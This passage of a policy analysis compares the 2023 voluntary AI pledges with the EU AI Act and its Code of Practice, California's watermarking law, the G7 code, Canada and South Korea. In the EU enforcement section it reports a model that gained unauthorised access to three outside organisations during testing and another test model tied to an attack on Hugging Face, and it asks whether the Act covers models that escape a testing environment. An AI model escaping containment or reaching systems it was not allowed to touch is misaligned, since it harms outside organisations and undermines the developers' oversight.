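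A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The second is when the company searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

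After release, companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is at least as safe as an existing one. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These requirements are stricter than pledge 1, in which companies promised that independent experts would take part but kept control over the experts' access and independence.

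**Security of model weights.** Under the Code, a company's defences should at least withstand insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Companies must also consider other attackers they expect. For the most valuable models, these would presumably include foreign intelligence services, though the Code does not explicitly include them in the minimum.

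The measures for unreleased weights include:

- a register of every device and place that holds a copy;
- encryption in storage and transit;
- background checks on people who could gain access to the weights;
- a review at least every six months of which people and software have access;
- isolated environments to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The developer in the earlier example could hardly claim to have done so, because it kept its weights on an office server open to hundreds of employees.

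Like pledge 3, this commitment ends when a company publishes the model's weights. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain very little by stealing it.

The Code also mentions bug bounties, the subject of pledge 4, but its wording is too optional to make them a duty. The security measures include competitive bounties for public-facing parts of a company's network "as appropriate", and elsewhere the Code lists bounties only as one possible way to monitor a released model.

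**Incident deadlines.** The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

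The company updates its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Code would require a company to report the theft described in the section on California, in which an engineer sells a frontier model's weights to criminals and nobody is hurt. It is less clear whether the Act itself requires this. Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law, but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that a theft that hurt nobody, or an attack that did little damage, was not legally a serious incident.

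**Publication.** Each signatory sends the AI Office a detailed report on every covered model, including all test results relevant to its systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Signatories promise to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The public report promised in pledge 6 is therefore conditional even for signatories.

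### One model from training to release

Suppose a company that signed both the July 2023 pledges and the Code decides on 1 February 2027 to train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. It plans to release the model in Europe on 1 September. The model will be clearly more capable than GPT-4 but weaker than the best products then on sale.

If the pledges apply only to models more powerful than any already released when they come out, the company has not promised to red-team this model. The table uses the reading more favourable to the public, in which the pledges cover any model more powerful than the most powerful ones of July 2023.

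| Stage | 2023 pledges | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, February | Nothing | Notify the Commission by 15 February |
| Start of training, March | Guard the weights to the company's own standard | Guard them against the attackers defined in the Code; approve a safety framework by 15 March |
| During training | The same | Run lighter tests at points chosen in advance |
| Testing, July and August | Red-team in five subjects, with some outside experts | Assess all systemic risks and have independent evaluators test the model |
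| Release, 1 September | Publish a report on the model and its tests | Send the AI Office a full report, inform business customers and publish a training summary |
| After release | Work toward sharing information about risks | Report serious incidents and keep the full report up to date |

The Act itself requires the notification, the customer information and the training summary. Most of the other details come from the Code, and a company that had not signed it could propose different ones.

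The schedule is tight. If evaluators need 20 business days, they have to start by 4 August to finish by the release date, or sooner if the company wants time to act on their findings. A public call for evaluators would have to open by 7 July. The full report is due on 1 September, but a company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version and deliver the rest by 22 September.

Suppose the evaluators find that the model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Under the pledges, the company could release it anyway and leave the result out of its public report. The Code requires the company to add safeguards and reassess the model until the risk is acceptable by the criteria it set earlier. If the company released the model without doing so, the Commission could pursue it for failing to mitigate a systemic risk. This model would not bring the company under the frontier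 laws of California, New York and Illinois, because its training used fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers had a year to comply before the Commission could punish them. During that year, the AI Office discussed risk management with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It still prefers to start with such dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If they are not enough, the Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, or order the model off the market.

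The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A company with turnover below €500 million could be fined more than 3% of it, because the €15 million maximum would apply.

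Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can fine a company for failing to answer its questions or for giving incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can require access to the model, including its source code, and bring in independent experts. This power goes further than federal testing in the United States, where a developer can decline to hand over its model.

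A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how these evaluations and proceedings for fines work. Before the Commission fines a company, it must let the company see the file and respond to preliminary findings (the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* has the text).

The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers fully. Earlier in 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone. They had also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel, which the Office did set up (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

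By 26 August the Commission had taken its first formal step, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about their safety, security and training practices (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

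OpenAI then came under closer scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic for a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

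On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model by early December.

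### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The investigations may depend on an exemption for research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Lawyers who doubt that it does rely on two provisions, both of which appear in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for those purposes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

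This argument is strong for a model the company had not yet released, like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack. If the Act did not yet apply to that model, the company had no duty under Article 55 to secure it or report the incident. The argument would not help with a model already on sale in Europe.

The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code's risk management measures also apply throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so a court would give the Code limited weight on this point.

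The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* points out. This exclusion probably does not apply to OpenAI's test, although the attack on a real company had real-world effects. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory for its intended purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its test inside an isolated environment.

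A company might also have already been using the model for its own work. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. This would help the Commission only if the company used the model as a working tool inside the EU, not if it only tested the model in California.

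The Commission would have its easiest case after the model was released. Once a company places a model on the European market, it must have assessed the model's systemic risks, and an assessment that ignored an escape during testing would be hard to defend. The Commission could then penalise the company for the poor assessment without deciding whether the Act applied on the day of the attack. It could not do this to a company that kept the model for internal research and never released it in Europe.

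## Watermarking and labelling laws

California and the European Union have both made Pledge 5, on marking AI-generated audio and images, a legal duty. SB 53 turned other pledges only into duties to disclose, but California's separate AI Transparency Act requires companies to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce. The EU rule also covers text. Both laws apply to small companies that never signed the pledges. Their main weakness is that ordinary editing can remove or damage the marks, and legislators in both places allowed for this in the wording.

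### How the marks work and how they fail

In pledge 5, the companies promised a watermark or provenance data, as well as tools or APIs (connections that let other software use a service) for checking whether an item came from their system. The White House text also commits them, more loosely, to work with standards bodies "as appropriate" on a technical framework for telling AI-generated content from users' own.

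Provenance data usually takes the form of a signed record attached to the file. Under C2PA, the best-known industry standard, the process has three steps:

1. The generator writes a record of which system made the image and when.
2. It computes a digital fingerprint of the image and signs the record and fingerprint with a secret key.
3. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature.

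If someone alters the picture or the record, the two no longer match. This makes a signed record hard to forge, but the record is still very easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and a website that strips metadata from uploads deletes the record. Cropping may leave the record in place but changes the picture's fingerprint, so the check fails unless the editing program signs a new record.

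A watermark avoids this problem because it consists of tiny changes to the pixels or the sound itself, and it fails more gradually. In a simplified example, an image carries 100 hidden bits, and a detector reports a watermark if it reads at least 75 correctly. An unmarked image would match about 50 by chance, and only about one in 3.5 million unmarked images would reach 75.

| Chance that editing makes the detector misread a bit | Share of marked images it still detects |
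|---|---|
| 20% | 91% |
| 30% | 16% |

A little more compression or cropping can therefore make a fairly reliable watermark nearly useless. The company could lower the threshold to 65 bits, which would raise the detection rate from 16% to about 88%. But the detector would then wrongly flag about one in 570 unmarked images, or about 1,750 a day on a platform that receives a million genuine photographs daily.

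Watermarks can also mislead people when they work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the act, describes how a user can feed a real photograph into a generator, get it back unchanged except for a watermark, and then present it as a fake. The committee also wrote that screenshots, compression software and programs like Photoshop strip watermarks "relatively easily", and that it is far less clear how to watermark text than images. It offered no measurements, and watermarks differ a lot in how much editing they survive, so its claim about removal probably fits some much better than others.

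Evidence on how many companies mark their output is also limited. Wang and colleagues found an average of 84% among signatories with audio or image models, but this figure does not measure whether the marks survived editing, and it excludes the many small image generators whose developers never signed the pledges.

### California's AI Transparency Act

Executive Order 14110 asked only for federal guidance on watermarking, but California passed a law. State Senator Josh Becker's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, was signed on 19 September 2024 and was due to take effect in January 2026. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms and camera makers. On 30 September 2026 another Becker bill, SB 1000, rewrote much of the act with immediate effect, so the original requirements applied for only about two months.

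California's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) covered anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had over a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed the user threshold. Unlike SB 53, the act also has no compute or revenue threshold, so a two-person start-up with a public image generator now has the same duties as Google.

| Part of pledge 5 | SB 942, as first enacted | The act since SB 1000 |
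|---|---|---|
| Watermark, provenance data or both | A hidden disclosure in images, video and audio | The same, to the extent technically feasible |
| Identifier of the service or model | Names of the company and system, the version, the time and a unique identifier | The same, plus whether the system created or altered the content |
| No need to identify the user | The checking tool must not reveal personal data | The tool may reveal it only with the person's express consent |
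| Tools or APIs for checking content | A free public tool that also works through an API | The same, but the company may direct users to another firm's tool |
| No visible label promised | Users must have the option of a visible label | No visible label required |
| No deadline | January 2026, later August 2026 | In force |

The act follows the pledge closely, including on the API. It is stricter on most points and lacks the pledge's exemption for content that people can readily tell from reality, so a company has to mark even an obvious cartoon.

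It is less clear whether the act protects users' identities better than the pledge did. The act restricts what the checking tool reveals and what companies do with personal information from the tool. But it does not define the "unique identifier" in each disclosure, which a company could probably match to the account that made the image.

Two exemptions remain. One covers services that provide only video games not made by users. The other, which lasts until 2029, covers systems designed mainly as assistive technology. Disability Rights California had pointed out that people with conditions such as ALS, which can take away speech, use AI voices in place of their own. A mark could present their words as synthetic and reveal their disability. A company that falsely claims the assistive technology exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 a day, compared with $5,000 for other violations, according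 to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026).

A company that ran a generator without marking its output for a year would owe about $1.8 million, at $5,000 a day. That is more than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, but trivial for a large developer. The act doesn't specify whether each unmarked image is a separate violation, which could make the total much larger. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue, so enforcement depends less on one office's priorities than it does under SB 53.

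### Why California dropped the visible label

SB 942 required companies to include a hidden label and to offer users a visible one. Users could decline the visible label, and anyone trying to deceive people presumably would have done so.

Becker gave a different reason for removing the option, arguing that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. TechNet, a technology industry group, called visible labelling "unfeasible". The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to the change because a visible label is the easiest way for a consumer to learn where content came from.

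Becker's argument is sound, but it also applies to hidden marks. Once platforms start showing users which images carry provenance data, people may conclude that images without it are real. The change also left a three-month gap, because platforms do not have to display hidden disclosures until 1 January 2027. Until then, viewers may have to run an image through a checking tool to learn anything from its hidden disclosure.

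From that date, AB 853 requires social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users to:

- detect provenance data that complies with widely adopted standards;
- show users whether such data is available and which system or device made the content;
- let users inspect the data;
- avoid knowingly stripping it, to the extent technically feasible.

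From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must ensure that their new devices embed provenance data by default, where this is feasible and fits the standards, so that people can verify real recordings as well as identify artificial ones. Pledge 5 contained nothing comparable, because no company signed it as a platform or camera maker.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European duty is shorter and broader. In the European Union's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is marked in a machine-readable format and "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". It does not require the mark to name the service, and it does not expressly require a free public checking tool.

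The EU's rules go well beyond pledge 5 by including text, where watermarking is weakest. A sentence has far fewer places to hide a signal than a photograph, and paraphrasing it may erase the signal. The European Commission's guidelines ease the problem by excluding source code and short sequences of letters, numbers or symbols, but essays and news articles remain covered. The law firm Stephenson Harwood also lists alt-text, the short image descriptions that screen readers use, as excluded.

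The duty to mark AI-generated output took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, gave systems released before that date until 2 December to comply. The stated reason for the delay, which has now ended, was to let providers adapt without disrupting the market. During the delay, an image generator released in July could lawfully produce unmarked images, while one released in mid-August had to mark them from the first day.

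Article 50 also covers deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. They must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. A publisher can leave such text unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which is separate from the code for general-purpose models. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026 and judged it adequate on 8 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Providers that sign it generally have to use several layers of marking, such as metadata and a watermark.

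The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Six of the sixteen companies that made the 2023 pledges accepted the section for providers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta signed despite having refused to sign the other code. Adobe, Amazon, Apple and Stability AI, which all make image generators, are not on the list.

As with the other code, companies that don't sign must justify their own methods, and signing does not guarantee compliance. The Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and removes the Commission's power to approve them through an implementing act, a form of binding EU legislation.

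The chairs of the group that drafted the code's marking rules said California's act had played "an instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate those rules. Their statement appears in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, a press release from Becker's office, which had an interest in emphasising the act's influence. The act could have influenced the code but not Article 50, which the EU had already adopted when Newsom signed SB 942.

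**Enforcement.** The maximum fine is the same as for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. But for small and mid-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover can be fined at most €60,000. The AI Office generally supervises systems built by the same company or group that developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most of the others, which will probably include many small image generators.

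The Digital Omnibus also created a direct way to make a voluntary promise binding. If the AI Office opens proceedings over a system it supervises, the company can offer commitments to bring itself into compliance, and the Office can make them binding by decision. Breaking one can lead to a fine. The White House had no similar power over the 2023 signatories.

### China and India

China and India also require visible labels, which makes their rules more useful to people scrolling through a feed. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, and India's amendments to its rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026.

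| | Hidden mark from the generator | Visible label | Text covered | Duties of online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | No longer | No | From 2027, read and display standard provenance data |
| EU | Yes | Deepfakes and some text, by deployers | Yes | None specific to platforms in Article 50 |
| China | Yes, in the file's metadata | Yes, where content could mislead the public | Yes | Check the metadata and label confirmed or suspected AI content |
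| India | Yes, where technically feasible | Yes, on realistic content | No | Large platforms obtain users' declarations and check them |

China's platform rule is the most ambitious because it requires platforms to label content as suspected AI output even when the metadata is gone, if they find other traces of generation. This helps when marks have been stripped but relies on guesswork, so platforms will sometimes label genuine recordings as artificial. In India, a platform that ignores the rules risks losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts, which could cost it far more than California's daily penalty. South Korea also has a labelling duty.

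### One image after it leaves the generator

Suppose a Californian uses a popular image generator in February 2027 to make a realistic picture of a bridge collapsing. The company attaches a signed record and its own watermark, as it should. The user crops the picture, takes a screenshot and posts it on a large social network.

The screenshot doesn't contain the signed record. The watermark may have survived, but the network only has to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, so it has no duty to search for the company's watermark if that uses a private format. The network also hasn't stripped the record, which was gone before the upload. It shows the picture without any notice.

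A viewer who doubts a picture of a collapsed bridge can upload it to an AI company's free detection tool, which may well find the watermark if that company's generator made the picture. But the tool is only required to recognise that company's output, and the viewer doesn't know which generator was used. With ten popular generators, the viewer might need to try ten tools, and ten negative results would still not prove that the bridge had collapsed.

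The picture could therefore mislead thousands of people even though the company and the network had both obeyed California law. Under Article 50, a European who posted it for work would have to disclose that it was a deepfake, but someone who wanted to cause a panic probably would not comply.

SB 1000 addresses one cause of this problem. Under SB 942, companies could embed information in formats that platforms had no duty to read. The disclosure must now follow or be compatible with widely recognised industry standards. That should help with files that people share intact, but a screenshot still does not preserve a standard signed record.

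### What "technically feasible" requires

According to Paul, Weiss, the European Commission has not identified any single technique that currently meets the AI Act's standards, so it expects providers to combine several. Combining them helps because they fail in different ways, but a screenshot followed by heavy compression could defeat both metadata and a watermark.

A law can reasonably require marks that do not always survive. Most people who share AI images are not trying to hide where they came from, so a mark that lasts through ordinary sharing will inform many viewers. But legislators could set a standard nobody can meet, or one so flexible that any effort meets it. California and the EU both try to avoid these problems by requiring marks to work well, but only as far as is feasible.

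Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, and providers can also take cost into account. California's SB 942 required companies to include a hidden disclosure regardless of feasibility, which limited only how much information the disclosure carried and how hard it was to remove. SB 1000 moved the feasibility qualification to the start, so it now limits the whole duty.

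A company would have a weak case for marking nothing on the grounds that no mark is truly permanent and compliance therefore isn't feasible. The duty applies "to the extent" it is feasible, and the act allows marks that are "extraordinarily difficult to remove" as an alternative to permanent ones. A company that can attach a signed record but has no durable watermark should at least attach the record.

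SB 1000 also deleted the word "reasonable", which appeared beside "technically feasible" in SB 942. Companies in California may therefore find it harder than those in Europe to argue that a better watermark would cost too much. This could matter most to the small developers the act now covers, although they can use another firm's checking tool.

A violation will be easy to prove if a generator adds no mark, but harder if the mark is poor, because the state would have to show that a stronger one was feasible at the time. The best evidence would probably be a competitor's product. If one company's watermark usually survives a screenshot and another's never does, the second company would struggle to argue that a durable mark was infeasible, unless the first company's method was secret or patented. The legal standard can therefore rise as the technology improves, without new legislation.

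Watermarking is least likely to be feasible for open-weight models, since a user who downloads the model can often delete the code that adds the watermark. California deals with this through licences. A company that learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that companies do not have to monitor or investigate licensees. Anonymous downloaders are not identifiable, so the rule will rarely reach the people most likely to want unmarked images. From January 2027, sites that host models for download may not knowingly offer generators that leave out the required disclosures, which should make altered versions harder to find but will not affect copies that people already have.

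## The G7 code, Canada and South Korea

In July 2023 the White House promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct for AI. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of rich democracies, published one that October, and it is still voluntary. Canada wrote its own voluntary code and meant to replace it with a statute, but the bill died in January 2025. South Korea passed a law whose safety duties for the most powerful models took effect in January 2026, although the government believed at the time that no existing model met the criteria.

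### The G7 code

G7 leaders welcomed the code in a statement on 30 October, the day President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and promised to keep it up to date (G7, 2023). Inflection AI, one of the first seven companies to sign the pledges, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code builds on the July commitments and extends them beyond the United States.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions, which include a counterpart to each of the eight White House pledges. Both documents call for an "appropriately secure environment" for model weights and an insider threat programme consistent with the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets.

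| Pledge | G7 action | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 1 | Adds nuclear risks, models that train other models, and threats to democratic values |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | Adds incident reports, and sharing with academia and civil society |
| 3. Security of model weights | 6 | Also covers algorithms, servers and datasets |
| 4. Bounties for outside reports | 2 | Companies need only consider them |
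| 5. Watermarks and provenance data | 7 | Not limited to audio and images, but applies only where technically feasible |
| 6. Public reporting | 3 | Adds risks to human rights |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 8 | Adds disinformation and intellectual property |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 9 | Adds the UN's development goals |

The other three actions concern published risk management policies, technical standards, and the handling of training data.

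The code is more demanding than the pledges in some respects. It has no clause limiting it to models more powerful than the current frontier. Under the code, companies should also reduce the risks their tests reveal and test "in secure environments", neither of which the pledges required.

But the code is weaker in form than the pledges, and it made none of them legally binding. The pledges were promises by named companies, while the code is a set of government recommendations that companies may endorse. A company that never endorsed the code breaks no promise by ignoring it, so even the FTC's case for treating a broken pledge as deception would not apply. The G7 asked companies to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and left each jurisdiction to do so in its own way.

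### Who reports to the OECD

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). In response, the OECD launched a standard questionnaire in February 2025 about how an organisation manages AI risks. Anyone can read the answers online.

The OECD publishes these answers in full without checking them, and filing a report does not certify that a company follows the code. By the end of November 2026 its list showed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Seven of the sixteen companies that made the 2023 pledges had reported at least once: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The list does not name Google, but the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names it among the first organisations to report,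 and an unnamed American entry appears in each year. Meta, Nvidia, Apple and xAI are absent.

Most of the other reports come from organisations that build no frontier models, including a French public transport company and a preparatory school in South Korea. The OECD has encouraged such organisations to report. In May 2026 it released a simpler version of the questionnaire for smaller firms, and more than 50 organisations promised to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). Amazon was one of them, but its only report on the list dates from October 2025.

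The scheme is at best a partial substitute for pledge 6, in which companies promised to report on each significant release. The OECD invites one update a year about the whole organisation, so a developer could release several models between reports.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates signed a second set of international promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Nine of them had made the White House pledges. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

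The Seoul text repeats the subjects of all eight pledges, in the same order, as a list of current best practices. It added a commitment that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025 (*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post, reproduces the wording). In the framework, a company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. It would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below the thresholds, a promise that went well beyond pledge 1.

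The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, created no legal duties, and include no penalty for a vague or missing framework. But they described a specific kind of document that legislators could require, and California's SB 53 later made large developers publish such a framework and follow it.

### Canada's code and the bill that died

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also proposed rewriting the country's privacy law. The bill was moving slowly when chatbots became popular, so in September 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced a voluntary code for advanced generative systems as an interim measure. Cohere, OpenText and Telus were among the first to sign, and all three have since reported to the OECD.

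The Canadian code covers much of the same ground as the pledges. Developers of systems available to the public promise to test them adversarially, publish their capabilities and limitations, and provide a free way to detect their output, starting with audio and video. They also promise to describe the types of data they trained on and to use outside audits before release. The White House had not asked for either. The code covers cybersecurity in general terms, without measures for model weights, and does not include bounties.

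The bill would have made several of these promises binding. As introduced, it covered "high-impact" systems but left the government to define them later, which critics attacked. In November 2023 Champagne proposed amendments with separate requirements for general-purpose systems. Developers would have had to assess and reduce risks, test whether their safeguards worked, publish a plain description of the system, and make their best efforts to ensure that people could recognise its output as AI-generated. Pledges 1 and 5 would have become duties to act, and pledge 6 a duty to disclose. A company that broke the bill's main requirements could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

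The bill never came to a final vote. Justin Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would resign as prime minister, and the prorogation of Parliament that day ended every government bill still in progress. Evan Solomon, whom the next government appointed as Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that he would not reintroduce the bill in full and would put less emphasis on regulation. Canada appears to have passed no general AI statute since. That leaves only the code, which was meant as an interim measure until the bill became law and makes none of the pledges a legal duty.

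### South Korea's safety duties

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea. Its safety duties apply to "high-performance" models, and an implementing decree sets the threshold.

The decree uses the American figure of 10^26 operations. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) correctly describes this as a cumulative total over training. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the most detailed English account, gives it as operations per second, a measure of computing speed. The speed threshold for reporting a computing cluster under Biden's order was a millionth of that.

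Eichen explains that a model falls under the Korean rules only if it meets the compute requirement, represents the state of the art, and could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

The developer of such a model has to:

- run a risk management programme that identifies, assesses and reduces risks throughout the model's life;
- have the assessments done by staff who are independent of its development, business and marketing teams;
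- set up a team to monitor and respond to safety incidents;
- report an incident to the Ministry of Science and ICT within 24 hours of learning of it, with further reports within seven and 15 days;
- send the ministry documents on these measures within three months of determining that the model is covered.

Some of this detail is more binding than the rest. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four layers of rules, from the act down to guidelines with no legal force. The act requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks, so pledge 1 has become a duty to act. Whether developers must use red-teaming is less certain, because Eichen lists it as one source of information about risks. The risks to look for include bias, which the American frontier laws leave out.

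South Korea's incident rule may be much broader than California's. Eichen's examples of incidents include loss of control and harmful outputs, and an incident must significantly affect safety or rights but need not injure anyone. If the Korean act covered its model, a company whose model broke out of a test and attacked another firm would therefore find it harder to argue that it had nothing to report.

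### Does any model meet the criteria?

In January 2026, the South Korean government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria for its safety rules, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). Compute is unlikely to have been the only reason, since the research group Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and OpenAI was already defending its compliance with that law in February 2026.

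The government must therefore have based its belief on the two additional criteria, or on a lack of reliable figures from developers, who seldom publish their training compute. Developers have released much more capable models since then, and it is unclear whether the ministry has changed its view. If it has not, South Korea's frontier safety duty currently applies to nobody.

Some legislators already consider the act inadequate. On 3 August, Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced an amendment that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. It was one of nine bills to amend the act in about six weeks, according to the iNews24 article *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). If the state could designate models, the ministry would not have to rely on a compute figure that only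 the developer knows.

### Labels, fines and the grace period

The labelling duty already affects many companies. It covers generated text as well as images, audio and video. Pledge 5 was a promise by developers, but this duty falls on the business that offers the service to users, so a company that only supplies a model to other firms does not have to label anything.

Businesses can use a visible label or a machine-readable one such as a watermark, but if they use a machine-readable label, they must also tell the user once in a form people can read. Deepfakes always need a notice that people can perceive. Under the guidelines, a generated video must show a logo throughout, with lighter rules for artistic works.

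Companies have struggled to apply this. By September 2026, 212 of the 461 online questions to the ministry's help desk concerned transparency, according to 조's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (Electronic Times, 2026). One of the summer's bills would require developers to add the machine-readable mark and service providers to add the visible one, bringing the law closer to pledge 5.

| Pledge | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Outcome |
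|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Identify, assess and reduce risks | Duty to act |
| 2. Information sharing | Report safety incidents to the ministry | Duty to disclose |
| 3. Security of model weights | Nothing specific to weights | No duty |
| 4. Bounties for outside reports | None | No duty |
| 5. Watermarks and provenance data | Label generated content | Duty to act, for service providers |
| 6. Public reporting | Send safety documents to the ministry, not the public | Duty to disclose |
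| 7. Research on societal risks | None | No duty |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | None for companies | No duty |

The maximum fine for a breach is 30 million won, or about $20,300, roughly a fiftieth of the maximum under SB 53. Jie reports that the ministry can impose it only on a company that has ignored an order to correct the problem. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* gives the same account for the safety duties, but also lists fines for failing to tell users that a service relies on AI or to appoint a local representative.

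Even these fines are on hold for at least a year. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that in December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves but promised to suspend fines temporarily. The grace period also covers investigations, but Eichen notes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during it.

### Why only South Korea legislated

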